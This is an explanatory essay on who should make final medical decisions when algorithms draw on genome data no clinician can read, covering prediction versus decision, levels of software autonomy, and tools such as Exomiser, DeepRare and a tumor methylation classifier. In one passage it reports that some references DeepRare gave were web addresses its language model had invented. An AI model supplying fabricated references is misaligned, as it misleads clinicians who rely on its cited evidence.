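# Who should make the final medical decision when an algorithm uses data no clinician can examine

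## The question and the terms it needs

Medical algorithms are rules or computer programs that turn data about a patient into a prediction, such as the probability of a disease, or a treatment recommendation. Some use data that no doctor could read through and weigh, and the human genome is the clearest example. Clinicians (doctors and others who treat patients) know things about a patient that nobody has written down and no algorithm receives. People disagree about what these two facts imply for who should make the final medical decision. The disagreement dates back at least to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical and statistical prediction. Recent comparisons, like the one Angelo (2026) describes in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*, have intensified it.

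### One patient, two opinions

Suppose a 30-year-old woman has injected insulin since she was diagnosed with diabetes two years ago. Her doctor suspects maturity-onset diabetes of the young (MODY), an inherited form caused by a fault in a single gene. MODY accounts for under 4% of diabetes diagnosed before 30. Her body still makes some insulin, and her blood tests show none of the antibodies typical of type 1 diabetes. She once mentioned, on her way out of an appointment, that she had skipped her injections for a week on holiday and felt well. The doctor remembers this but never wrote it down.

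A laboratory then checks the genes in which MODY faults occur and finds no faults. From the same sample it calculates a genetic score for type 1 diabetes, the autoimmune form that leaves the body with almost no insulin, and her score is high. If the score is right, she needs insulin for life and doctors can stop looking for a faulty gene. Her doctor, thinking of the holiday, still believes she has one. Who should make the final decision?

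The patient is invented, but laboratories can already produce such a score. Murray Leech, Sriram and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility of a type 1 diabetes genetic risk score*, calculated it for 1,129 insulin-treated people whose doctors had sent samples to a laboratory in Exeter, England, because they suspected MODY. Gene testing confirmed MODY in 228. For the other 901, the researchers compared the group's average score with the averages of people known to have type 1 and type 2 diabetes, and estimated that 26% had type 1. They then marked 145 people as probable type 1, using cut-offs above which, in their simulations, at least 80% of people had the disease. These 145 were younger at diagnosis, thinner, and made less insulin than the rest, as is typical of type 1. But the study did not follow them to find out how many had been classified correctly, and even if the 80% figure holds,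 up to one in five would be wrong. The researchers warn against presenting a high score as a definitive diagnosis.

The doctor's impression shouldn't be presumed correct either. According to *A type 1 diabetes genetic risk score discriminates between type 1 diabetes*, doctors initially misdiagnose about 40% of adults with type 1 diabetes as having type 2, which often delays insulin. Doctors also make the opposite mistake. *The challenges of identifying and studying type 1 diabetes in adults* reports that about one in six people with a long-standing clinical diagnosis of type 1 still make insulin at levels typical of type 2.

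The Exeter score is an imperfect example of the wider problem because a doctor could check it with a pocket calculator. It uses only ten places in the genome. At each place, the laboratory counts how many copies of the riskier version the patient carries (none, one or two) and multiplies the count by a fixed weight. It then adds up the ten results. The hard cases arise when the input is the whole genome.

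### Prediction and decision

The doctor disagrees with the score about a prediction, which here means an estimate of what is or will be true of a patient. A decision is a choice about what to do given that prediction. *Improving Clinical Decision Making by Excising the Physician's Judgment* (Schwab, 2006) gives an example from prostate cancer. A table that Partin and colleagues published in 1997 gives the probability that a man's cancer has spread beyond the prostate, based on the cancer's stage, the level of a protein in his blood and the tumor's grade. The probability does not settle the treatment. Schwab points out that physicians will view the same figure differently in a patient of 45 and in one of 70.

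Suppose a harsh treatment does an amount of good B if the cancer has spread and an amount of harm H if it has not, and let p be the probability of spread. On average, the treatment is worth having when pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H/(B + H). If B is three times H for the younger man, who has decades to gain, his threshold is 25%. If B and H are equal for the older man, his threshold is 50%. A prediction of 40% therefore justifies treating the first man but not the second, though it may be equally accurate for both. These values of B and H are invented. In practice somebody has to supply them, and they cannot be derived from data about tumors alone.

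One standard for judging predictions is calibration, which means that the probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the men to whom the table gives a 70% chance of spread, the cancer should have spread in about 70%. One patient's outcome can't confirm or refute that figure, so checking it requires many patients, preferably ones whose data weren't used to build the table. Partin and colleagues had 4,133 cases, and Schwab suggests that they could have built the table from 2,500 of them and tested it on the rest.

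A well-calibrated rule can still be useless. Murray Leech and colleagues estimate that about 20% of the people referred to Exeter had type 1 diabetes. A rule that gave each of them a 20% chance would be well calibrated, but it could not tell one patient from another. Calibration also depends on the group to which a rule is applied. Among the Exeter patients without a MODY gene, type 1 was common in children under ten (about 76%) and much rarer in adults (about 17%), so the same score means different things at different ages. To count as a probable case, a young child needed only to score above the bottom 2% of known type 1 patients, while an adult had to score above 76% of them. The researchers set no cut-offs for people of non-European ancestry because they lacked suitable comparison groups.

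### The powers inside a final decision

The final decision is the choice of action that takes effect unless someone with the power to reverse it does so. It involves at least four powers, so the question "Who decides?" has several answers for each patient.

- To recommend is to propose an action that does nothing until somebody adopts it.
- To act by default is to have one's choice take effect if nobody objects.
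- To override is to act against the algorithm's output, putting another action in its place.
- To veto is to block an action without choosing a substitute. A patient who refuses insulin has this power; she cannot oblige her doctor to prescribe something else.

The American Medical Association (AMA) has already made most of these distinctions in order to name the codes that US doctors use to report and bill their services. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which its editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts medical software by its output. Software is "assistive" if it supplies relevant data without calculating a score or drawing a conclusion. It is "augmentative" if it calculates a risk score but leaves the interpretation to a clinician, as a bare genetic score for diabetes would. Software that draws its own conclusions is "autonomous", at one of three levels. At Level I, the software recommends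 an action, and a clinician must implement or reject the recommendation. At Level II, an action is impending, and the clinician has a reasonable opportunity to stop it first, for instance through an alert. At Level III, the software starts the action itself, and the action continues unless a clinician intervenes.

Suppose the woman's doctor is overworked and never opens the message about her score. At Level I, nothing happens. At Level II, the laboratory's system cancels further gene tests on Friday, as it had announced. At Level III, it has already cancelled them. The doctor has the authority to object in all three cases, and a hospital could truthfully describe each as having a human in the loop. Yet on the definition above, the algorithm makes the final decision at Levels II and III, in the limited sense that its output takes effect unless a person steps in. The doctor can reverse that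 decision, but this power is useful only to the extent that the doctor has the time and attention to use it.

### What a genome is, and why nobody reads one

A genome is a person's complete set of DNA. Scientists write it as a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T, each standing for a chemical unit called a base. The figures in *Human Genomic Variation*, a fact sheet from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, give about 3 billion letters for one copy. Most cells hold two copies, one from each parent, so each of these cells has about 6 billion letters.

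A variant is a difference between a person's string and a reference string that researchers pieced together from several people. On average, a person has about 5 million single-letter variants, 600,000 short insertions or deletions, and 25,000 larger changes in which stretches are missing, added, reversed or moved. Together they involve about 27 million letters, or 0.4% of the total. Most have no effect, but a small fraction affect health. Some of these cause a disease outright, as in cystic fibrosis, and others slightly raise or lower the risk of a common disease such as diabetes.

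When geneticists in Manchester, England, printed a single copy of the genome, it filled 122,976 pages in 130 volumes. Manchester University NHS Foundation Trust's *Manchester Centre for Genomic Medicine prints entire human genome* (2019) puts the reading time at around 100 years. A doctor who read only the variants, at one second each, could get through all 5.6 million in about 195 eight-hour working days. Weighing them would be harder, because the doctor would have to know what each variant does, keep millions of mostly tiny effects in mind, and combine them. If the effect of one variant can depend on another, there are nearly 16 trillion pairs to consider, which would take about half a million years at one second per pair. Data are unsurveyable when no person could read through and weigh them, however much time was allowed.

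Software produces even the list of variants, so a clinician who "looks at the genome" is looking at the end result of several processing steps. *Artificial intelligence for genomic medicine* (Raza, 2020) describes these steps. A sequencing machine turns a sample into millions of short fragments of text. Programs reassemble the fragments, compare the result with the reference and list the differences. Specialists and further programs then try to establish what the differences mean, a slower stage that can take from days to months.

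An opaque model is one whose steps from input to output a person cannot follow, whatever the size of the input. Opacity is easy to confuse with unsurveyable data, but either can occur without the other. A weighted sum over a million genetic variants is a clear procedure applied to data nobody can survey. A deep neural network, a program that passes its input through many layers of calculation, may be impossible to follow even when the input is a single page of blood results.

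### Who has access to what

The disagreement over the woman with diabetes arises partly because nobody has all the relevant information.

| Information | Who has access to it | In the diabetes example |
|---|---|---|
| The raw genome | The algorithm | The DNA sequence from her sample |
| The written record | The algorithm and the clinician | Age at diagnosis, antibody tests, insulin doses |
| Unrecorded clinical information: what the clinician perceives or knows and the algorithm does not receive | The clinician | The week of skipped injections |
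| The patient's aims | The patient, and others only if she tells them | How much she minds injecting; whether she wants children who might inherit a faulty gene |

Some of these boundaries can shift. The doctor could type the holiday story into the record, and the woman could say what she wants. But the doctor cannot get past the boundary around the genome by making more effort.

### Four answers

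*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, argues that the algorithm should decide, at least in what it calls cognitive tasks: questioning the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing in line with guidelines and managing chronic disease. Its authors include Zeke Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, and the venture investor Vinod Khosla. They expect AI alone to do better than physicians alone. They also expect it to do better than physicians and AI together, because they think a human assigned to correct the AI's errors will probably make its performance worse. Part of their case is a forecast. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes their conclusion that superior autonomous AI will likely be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".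 Their case also rests on large language models, which work mainly with text, so applying it to genome algorithms requires a further inference.

The medical associations hold that the clinician decides. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) requires that a licensed physician review all AI outputs and "retain final authority" over them before they affect care. Read strictly, this would rule out the AMA's Level III, though the same statement says AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently under human accountability. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarizes a commentary by two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who reach a similar position because they believe somebody must answer for the choice. They are willing to let AI identify the patient's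 condition, but they want the clinician, working with the patient, to choose which risks that patient should accept.

Others would divide the decision. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol propose that in radiology, the reading of medical images, AI and doctors take separate responsibilities instead of going over the same work. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one version, in which AI, a radiologist or both handle a case depending on how complex and clear it is. If diabetes cases were divided this way, the algorithm might determine the type of disease automatically when a patient's genetic score is very high or very low, and send the scores in between to a doctor. Dividing by task instead might mean that the algorithm determines the type of diabetes in every case and people decide the treatment.

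The fourth answer is that the patient decides. Fewer writers argue for it than for the others, perhaps because so many take some form of it for granted. Schwab wants to remove the physician's intuition from prediction as far as possible, but still writes of "the physician's recommendation and the patient's decision". The World Medical Association insists on the physician's authority, but also says that patients should be able, where feasible, to refuse AI-mediated interventions and ask for a purely human assessment, and that they should be able to dispute a recommendation they believe is wrong. These rights would let patients veto or challenge a decision, but not make it. A patient who does decide also needs a prediction to base the decision on, and the woman with diabetes has two that conflict.

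## Genome data: what a clinician cannot read and what can still be checked

The doctor in the diabetes example could recalculate the patient's score because it has only ten terms. With a score that draws on a million variants, the doctor would have to rely on a computation that nobody can repeat by hand. Mathematicians met a similar problem in 1976, when Appel and Haken used a computer to prove the four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions always differ. The theorem had gone unproved for 124 years. They reduced all possible maps to a list of more than a thousand arrangements, and the computer worked through them. They acknowledged that these computations made the proof longer than their colleagues had traditionally accepted. *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (Calude, 2001) recounts how the proof made mathematicians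 question what counts as a proof.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko took up that question in a 1979 article, *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*. He called a proof surveyable if a mathematician can read it step by step and find it convincing. Nobody could do this with the four-color proof, because part of the argument existed only as a long computer run. Tymoczko concluded that people who accepted the theorem did so partly on empirical grounds, because they trusted the machine and its program to have worked properly. Secco and Pereira (2017) describe how the dispute came to involve Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments.

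Mathematicians eventually got around this difficulty by rewriting the doubtful part of the argument in a strict formal language and running it through a proof checker, a program that people can inspect. Medicine can copy this only in part, because a proof checker shows that a conclusion follows from axioms, and no axioms specify what a genetic variant does in a human body. A second program could confirm that a laboratory had added up a million numbers correctly, but the prediction based on the total could still be wrong.

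### Unsurveyable, opaque and withheld

Tymoczko was writing about reasoning, but with genomes the difficulty begins earlier, with the data. Two other obstacles have different remedies, though they can look the same to a doctor who receives an unexplained result.

| Obstacle | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld information | A company keeps the ten weights in a diabetes score secret | Publishing the weights |
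| Opaque model | A neural network predicts kidney failure from one page of blood results | A model with steps a person can follow, if one predicts as well |
| Unsurveyable data | A published formula adds up a million variants | Nothing the doctor could do with more time or better access |

Greatbatch, Garrett and Snape (2019), in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the current and future practice*, call a model's opacity the "black box phenomenon". When a model sums over a million variants, the procedure is easy to understand but the doctor cannot read through the input, so a more transparent model would not help. A list of the 20 variants with the largest weights would not help either, because the other 999,980 might together matter more.

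A doctor who can't examine an algorithm's input may still be able to check its output. It takes some effort to find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,633, but anyone can check the answer by multiplying 89 by 97. Similarly, an algorithm's output is checkable if a person can test it against independent evidence without repeating the search that produced it. When no such test exists, the doctor has to rely on the method's track record, which is how often its past outputs were right in similar cases.

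### Searching for one variant

Rare diseases offer the clearest example of a checkable output. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 7,000 rare disorders are known and about 80% have a genetic origin. Patients wait more than five years on average for a diagnosis. Many of these disorders come from a fault in a single gene, so the algorithm has to find one variant, or a pair, among everything else in the patient's DNA.

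To make the search smaller, laboratories often sequence only the exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins. The exome still contains tens of thousands of differences from the reference sequence. *An Improved Phenotype-Driven Tool for Rare Mendelian Variant Prioritization* (Cipriani, Pontikos and colleagues, 2020) describes how a free program called Exomiser narrows them down.

Exomiser first discards variants that appear too often in databases of other people's DNA, because a variant that causes a rare disease cannot be very common. Somebody has to choose the cut-off, and a very strict one can discard the variant that causes the disease. A recessive disease, for instance, appears only when both copies of a gene are faulty. If 1% of all copies carry the fault, only about one person in 10,000 will have two, so the disease is far rarer than the variant. *Phenotype-first patient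 matching with SimPheny identifies diagnostic candidates beyond curated gene associations* therefore used a cut-off of 2% when running Exomiser on patients with undiagnosed diseases.

Exomiser gives each surviving variant a frequency score of 1.13533 − 0.13533e^p, where p is the variant's frequency in percent. A variant found in no database scores 1. The score is 0.99 at a frequency of 0.1%, 0.77 at 1%, and 0.14 at 2%. Above 2%, Exomiser sets the score to zero.

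Exomiser's second score rates each variant's predicted effect from 0 (harmless) to 1 (damaging). Variants that cut a protein short automatically get a 1. For subtler changes, the program uses the highest score from the prediction tools the user has selected. It then multiplies this score by the first, so a variant with a predicted effect of 0.9 ends up with 0.90 if nobody else is known to carry it and 0.69 if its frequency is 1%.

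Exomiser also checks whether the variant fits the expected pattern of inheritance. If the disease is recessive, one faulty copy of the gene is not enough to cause it, so the program looks for a second fault in the same gene.

The last step is to compare each candidate gene with the patient's symptoms. Doctors enter the symptoms using the Human Phenotype Ontology, which has over 13,000 terms for bodily abnormalities. For Leber congenital amaurosis, a severe form of childhood blindness, ophthalmologists chose four: retinal dystrophy, visual impairment, involuntary eye movements, and a retina that gives no measurable electrical response to light. Exomiser compares the patient's terms with those recorded for each candidate gene in humans, mice and zebrafish, and with those for genes whose proteins interact with the candidate's protein. It then combines this match with the variant's score to produce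 a ranked list.

Cipriani and colleagues ran Exomiser on data from 134 people with inherited eye diseases whose causal variants clinicians and scientists had already identified without it. When given the symptom terms, Exomiser ranked the right variant first in 74% of cases and in the top five in 94%. Those figures fell to 3% and 27% without the terms.

The drop is so large because predictions of damage produce many false alarms. Cipriani and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 prediction methods on a public database of clinical variants, in which the median method wrongly flagged 35% of harmless variants. At that rate, 10,000 harmless variants would produce 3,500 false alarms. Even a correct prediction of damage can mislead because the damaged gene may have nothing to do with the patient's illness, as *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* explains.

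The genome data alone were almost useless for naming the cause in these patients until people who had examined patients added a few words describing them. Those words included specialist judgment, because three ophthalmologists had drawn up a fixed list of terms for each clinical diagnosis, and every patient with that diagnosis was given the same list. The 74% is a share of solved cases only. The full group had 340 patients, and the researchers left out 12 with known diagnoses because Exomiser could not yet handle their type of variant.

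### Testing the candidate

If the program ranks a variant in one gene first, the doctor can investigate that variant without understanding the ranking. The laboratory can sequence that position again by another method. It can test relatives to see whether a sick brother carries the variant and a healthy sister doesn't. If neither parent has it, the variant is new in the child, which for some diseases is strong evidence that it is the cause. The doctor can also search for earlier patients with the same variant and check whether they had the same illness.

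Some checks on a variant are weaker than they look because they reuse the evidence that ranked it. *A Phenotypic Paradigm for Cerebral Palsy Genetics* used a version of Exomiser that automatically grades variants under the standard American criteria, which cover rarity, predicted damage, inheritance, earlier reports and the match to symptoms. Several of these also moved the variant up the list, so a reviewer who counts them again is partly repeating the search. An independent test needs evidence that the ranking did not use.

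RNA can provide evidence that a variant is damaging. A cell copies a gene into RNA and cuts out the unneeded stretches before making the protein. A damaging variant can disrupt this process, and laboratories can measure the disruption. *Blood-based RNA-Seq of 5412 individuals with rare disease identifies new candidate diagnoses* looked for people who had both abnormal RNA from a gene and a suspicious variant in that gene, and found 74 potential diagnoses. Doctors already knew of 35, which suggests that the method can identify real causes. The other 39 were new candidates that needed further evidence.

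Doctors can also check a genome result by examining the patient again. In the eye-disease group, doctors had diagnosed only eye disease, but variants in four genes pointed to illnesses that affect more than the eyes. One was Batten disease, a fatal disorder of the nervous system. Doctors re-examined the patients and changed the diagnoses. They could not have read the tens of thousands of variants the computers had sorted, but once they had the name of a gene, they knew what else to look for.

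However, a doctor can only test what is on the list. England's Generation Study sequences newborns to find treatable genetic diseases early, and uses automatic filters to decide which variants a scientist will see. In *Assessment of the variant prioritization strategy for genomic newborn screening*, researchers ran those filters on 545 people with known genetic diagnoses. The filters flagged at least one of the responsible variants in 80.8% of them, so for roughly one person in five a scientist would have had nothing relevant to review. The working system may miss fewer, because it also uses a database of previously recorded variants to add to the list. The researchers switched that database off because their test cases came from it.

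A tool that helps doctors explain an existing illness can reasonably show more candidate variants. *Integration of Machine Learning-Based Pathogenicity Prediction and Phenotype Matching Improves Variant Prioritization* reports the developers' test of DiagAI on the exomes of 966 adults with unexplained kidney disease. The shortlist included the causal variant for 94.9% of the 196 people with a confirmed genetic diagnosis and missed it for the other ten. For the 770 without a confirmed diagnosis, nobody can tell whether the shortlist missed a causal variant.

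A genome search that finds no diagnosis can succeed later, because knowledge about genes grows and a sick child's symptoms become clearer. In *Partially automated whole-genome sequencing reanalysis of previously undiagnosed pediatric patients*, James, Clark and colleagues (2020) reanalysed the genomes of 48 seriously ill children at least a year after the first analysis had found no diagnosis. Software found a median of 79 new clinical features per child in the medical records. It also cut the number of variants that experts had to review by 90% compared with the laboratory's usual method. The reanalysis produced two new diagnoses (4.2%), but with so few children the true rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to about 14%.

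### Letting software do the whole search

In an intensive care unit, a doctor may need a genetic diagnosis within a day. *Diagnosis of genetic diseases in seriously ill children by rapid whole-genome sequencing* (Clark, Hildreth and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that automated nearly all the steps between the blood sample and a provisional diagnosis. The software extracted the child's symptoms from the electronic record. Of the symptoms it extracted, 80% were correct, and it found 93% of those it should have found. It then ranked genetic diseases by how closely they matched the symptoms and combined this with a ranking of the child's genetic variants.

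In 101 children with known genetic diseases, the software extracted an average of 4.3 features typical of the child's disease, whereas the experts had used 0.9 in their manual interpretation. In a retrospective test on 95 children, it recovered 97% of the diagnoses that experts had made by hand, and 99% of the diagnoses it proposed agreed with theirs. Because the experts' diagnoses were the standard, this test could not have shown that the software was better than the experts.

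The researchers also tried the system on seven seriously ill infants whose diagnoses were not yet known. It correctly diagnosed three and missed none that the experts found. It saved about 22 hours on average, and each of the three diagnoses affected the child's treatment. Three infants are too few to estimate an error rate. But because the result can be checked, a doctor can act on a named disease within hours while the laboratory confirms the variant.

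Newer systems add large language models. In DeepRare, which Zhao and colleagues developed and described in *Nature* in February 2026, a language model coordinates more than 40 tools. The system converts the doctor's notes into standard symptom terms and searches for relevant papers and similar patients. If there are genetic data, it also ranks the variants, using tools that include Exomiser. It then drafts a list of diseases and searches for evidence for and against each. If it rejects them all, it goes back and gathers more information. The doctor receives a ranked list with references.

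The developers tested DeepRare on patients from two Chinese hospitals who had exome data and genetically confirmed diagnoses. The figures show how often each method ranked the correct disease first.

| Hospital | Patients | DeepRare, symptoms only | DeepRare, symptoms and exome | Exomiser, symptoms and exome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, Shanghai | 168 | 39.9% | 69.1% | 55.9% |
| Hunan Children's | 162 | 33.3% | 63.6% | 58.0% |

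Adding the exome raised DeepRare's success rate by about 30 percentage points at both hospitals. DeepRare's advantage over the older program was less consistent, at about 22 patients in Shanghai but only nine in Hunan.

A separate test compared DeepRare with five physicians who each had at least ten years' experience of rare diseases. Both received the same symptom terms for 163 Xinhua patients, without genetic data. DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 64.4% of cases, against an average of 54.6% for the physicians, who could use search engines but not AI. This is a strong result for the software, but the physicians were unusually restricted. They never met the patients and had only terms extracted from somebody else's notes, so the comparison left out anything a doctor might have noticed in person.

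The paper's abstract also reports 95.4% expert agreement with DeepRare's "reasoning chains", which a reader could mistake for diagnostic accuracy. In 180 cases, ten specialists judged whether each reference was reliable and relevant to the diagnosis the system had reached. A wrong diagnosis can still have genuine references. Some of the references that failed were web addresses the model had invented.

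Doctors can check the references DeepRare gives, and the system's mistakes suggest how much that would help. Specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease was missing from DeepRare's top five. In 41%, the system had reasoned sensibly but weighed the symptoms badly. For instance, it sometimes gave too much weight to an antibody that occurs in many conditions and too little to a very low enzyme level that pointed to one disease. A specialist might well catch such a mistake by reading the explanation. In another 38.5%, it had confused two diseases that look alike, and a specialist could not tell those apart without a genetic test, however carefully they read the explanation. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) praises the system's interpretable design but adds that its clinical impact remains to be proven.

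*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) describes a still newer system, liteOdyssey, which starts from symptoms. A language model follows an expert's diagnostic procedure, which was written in plain English and revised whenever clinicians approved a correction. On 1,243 published cases, liteOdyssey ranked the right disease first 59.3% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the same model without the procedure and its tools. Clinicians can read and edit the whole procedure, but the language model is opaque, so reading the procedure does not reveal how the model applied it to a particular patient.

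The researchers then tested liteOdyssey on 515 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US program for people whom ordinary medical investigation has failed to diagnose. Its first suggestion was right in only 20.4% of cases, against 16.7% for the model alone. A doctor who relied on its accuracy in published cases would have badly overestimated its accuracy for a patient of this kind. Even so, a suggestion that is wrong four times in five may be worth having when the doctor can test it. Checking a wrong suggestion takes time and perhaps another laboratory test, but the suggestion does further harm only if somebody treats the patient before checking.

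### Polygenic scores

Most common diseases have no single responsible variant. A polygenic score instead adds up the small effects of many:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant that the person carries (none, one or two), and w is the variant's weight. Researchers estimate the weights by comparing the DNA of large numbers of people with and without the disease. The Exeter diabetes score is a sum of this kind, and so is this invented score with three variants:

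| Variant | Copies (x) | Weight (w) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| C | 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Total | | | 0.45 |

Variant C is protective, so its weight is negative. If the weights are logarithms of odds ratios, as they often are, this person's odds of disease are about 1.57 (e^0.45) times those of someone with none of the three variants. If that other person has a 5% risk, or odds of 1 to 19, the person in the table has odds of 1.57 to 19, a risk of about 7.6%.

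With a million variants, the arithmetic is the same but takes longer. Another laboratory could rerun the sum, but that would not show whether the weights were right. The doctor has no obvious way to find out from the patient. Testing the parents for variant A would not help, because many healthy people carry it. Examining the patient would not help either, because a person with a 7.6% risk of a future illness looks the same as a person with a 5% risk.

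The doctor therefore has to ask whether the score has proved well calibrated and whether researchers tested it on people similar to this patient. Similarity in ancestry is especially important. Many variants in these scores probably have no effect themselves, but serve as markers because people usually inherit them together with a nearby variant that does. These inheritance patterns differ between populations, so a weight that works in one population may be too large or too small in another. Greatbatch and colleagues warn more generally that an algorithm that learns from data skewed toward one group's risks and needs can lead to a lower standard of care for everyone else.

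Whether a doctor can check an output depends on what it describes about the patient as well as on the formula behind it. The Exeter score is a weighted sum, but it concerns a disease that the woman already has. Her doctor could measure how much insulin her body makes now and again in a few years. If she had type 1 diabetes, production would probably fall toward zero. If it stayed steady, the doctor's suspicion of a faulty gene would be more plausible. If a score instead estimated her risk of a disease she might get at 60, her doctor would have no such test when she was 30.

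### Classifying brain tumors by their DNA

Doctors need to know what kind of brain tumor a patient has, because some kinds are curable with surgery alone and others respond poorly to every treatment. Pathologists have traditionally identified the kind by looking at the tissue under a microscope. There are about 100 kinds, and pathologists often disagree about which one a patient has.

Capper, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *DNA methylation-based classification of central nervous system tumours*, developed another method, which classifies tumors by their methylation. Methylation is the attachment of small chemical tags to DNA, which influence whether a cell uses a gene. The pattern of tags across a tumor's genome reflects both the type of cell in which it began and the changes it has undergone since. The researchers sorted patterns from 2,801 samples into 91 classes, nine of them for normal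 or non-tumor tissue. They then trained a random forest, a model made of 10,000 decision trees. Each tree assigns a pattern to a class through a series of yes-or-no tests. A formula converts the trees' results into a probability for each class, and the classifier names a class only if its probability reaches 0.9.

A person could follow one decision tree, but not 10,000 of them while keeping track of their votes. The doctor therefore can't survey the data or trace how the model used it, and a pathologist who disagrees with the result can't identify which tree was wrong.

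The researchers tested the method on 1,155 new tumors while pathologists diagnosed the same tumors in the usual way, including standard molecular tests, without seeing the classifier's results. The tissue was unsuitable in 51 cases. The results for the other 1,104 were as follows.

| Result | Tumors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and pathologists agreed | 838 | 76% |
| They disagreed, and the pathologists changed their diagnosis | 129 | 12% |
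| They disagreed, and the pathologists kept their diagnosis | 10 | under 1% |
| Classifier found no matching class | 127 | 12% |

When the two disagreed, the researchers checked by examining the tissue again and ordering further tests, including sequencing particular genes and searching for genes that had fused together. They then sided with the classifier in 129 of 139 cases. In 92 of the 129, the tumor's official grade, a measure of how aggressive it is, also changed, rising in 53 cases and falling in 39.

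These further tests made the classifier's output partly checkable. A pathologist could not retrace the vote of 10,000 trees, but could look for a mutation or fusion typical of the predicted class. But the researchers re-examined only the tumors on which the two methods disagreed, so a tumor that both had misidentified would have counted as an agreement. One of the further tests was for missing or extra stretches of DNA, which the researchers could calculate from the same methylation measurements, so it may not have been fully independent.

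The ten unresolved cases show how hard it can be to apply a track record to one patient. Somebody who knew only that the classifier prevailed in 93% of disagreements would have sided with it in these ten as well. But that figure came mainly from tumors that closely resembled the reference samples, and these did not. On the researchers' map of all the samples, tumors with such misleading results often lay at the edges of the known classes or outside them. The part of a track record's definition that needs the most care is therefore "cases like the present one."

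The sample also contained more rare and difficult tumors than an ordinary hospital sees, because doctors had referred many of them for an expert opinion. When five outside centers tried the classifier on 401 tumors, they also changed 12% of diagnoses overall, but the rate ranged from 6% at one center to 25% at another. Capper and colleagues suggest the rate varied because the centers saw different mixes of tumors and some had done more molecular testing beforehand.

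When people cannot follow how a method reaches its answer, a result of "no class" is useful because it warns the doctor that the method's track record may not apply. *Multiomic neuropathology improves diagnostic accuracy in pediatric neuro-oncology*, a later study of children's tumors, used versions 9 to 11 of the classifier and found that 21.1% of tumors fitted no class with enough confidence.

Researchers have since moved to version 12, and its classes still need human interpretation. The study *Diffuse astrocytoma, AYA-type, frequently MAPK-altered* examined 47 tumors that version 12 had matched to a class labeled "adult-type diffuse high-grade glioma, IDH-wildtype, subtype B". The algorithm had grouped similar tumors together, but the researchers concluded that these were tumors of adolescents and young adults.

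### Whether genome data improve decisions

Exome data greatly improved DeepRare's diagnoses when the system also had the patient's symptoms, but Exomiser could hardly use exome data without symptoms. The results so far support a more limited claim than some researchers have made. They have argued almost from principle that more genomic detail will lead to better medicine. *Embracing the complexity of genomic data for personalized medicine*, by scientists at Duke University and a cancer center in Taipei, states that doctors and researchers "must" embrace the scale and complexity of these data to develop more precise forecasts of disease.

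A better prediction also does not guarantee a better decision. Suppose a preventive drug is worth taking only if a person's risk of disease exceeds 10%. The invented polygenic score above raised the estimate from 5% to 7.6%, so the person should decline the drug either way, even if the new figure is more accurate. If the threshold were 6%, the score would change the decision, and whether the new decision was better would depend on how well calibrated the score was for people like this one. This reasoning applies however many variants the score uses.

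There may also be no effective treatment. *An automated 13.5 hour system* describes Genome-to-Treatment, which diagnoses genetic diseases in 13.5 hours and gives advice on what to do next. In a small test, it correctly diagnosed all six infants. To prepare the advice, an expert panel reviewed 9,911 drugs, diets, devices and operations for 563 severe childhood diseases. The panel kept 1,527 of them, and for 142 of the diseases it kept none. A correct diagnosis of one of those 142 could still end a long search or help the parents decide whether to have another child, but it would not give the doctor an effective treatment to choose.

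Speed can also be misleading. Greatbatch and colleagues describe a study in which IBM's Watson took 10 minutes to analyze a brain cancer patient's genome and suggest a treatment plan, while human experts took 160 hours. When US hospitals tried to use Watson, doctors reportedly learned nothing new from its recommendations, and some contained worrying inaccuracies.

The tumor classifier has much better evidence behind it, but even that evidence concerns diagnoses rather than patient outcomes. A patient whose tumor moved to a higher grade may have received stronger treatment, with more side effects, and one whose tumor moved to a lower grade may have avoided it. If the new grades were right, many of these patients probably benefited. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to give the classifier's results to the doctors of randomly chosen patients, leave the other patients' doctors with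 only the microscope and the standard tests, and compare how long and how well the two groups lived.

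## What the clinician knows that the record leaves out

Exomiser needed the eye patients' symptoms to find the right variant, and it could use them only because someone had recorded them. Doctors and nurses also know things they never write down. The case for letting them make the final decision depends partly on how useful this knowledge is, which researchers have found ways to test.

### What goes unrecorded

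Clinicians notice some things that they don't record. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, give examples from hospital nursing. A patient may look paler as he needs slightly more oxygen, take longer to regain his blood pressure after a nurse turns him in bed, or seem a little less alert than usual. A busy nurse may not write these signs down. Lee (2020), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Better Than Human Clinicians in Predicting Patient Outcomes?*, argues that most of what clinicians pick up through their senses is missing from electronic records, and that the notes that mention it are limited and inconsistent.

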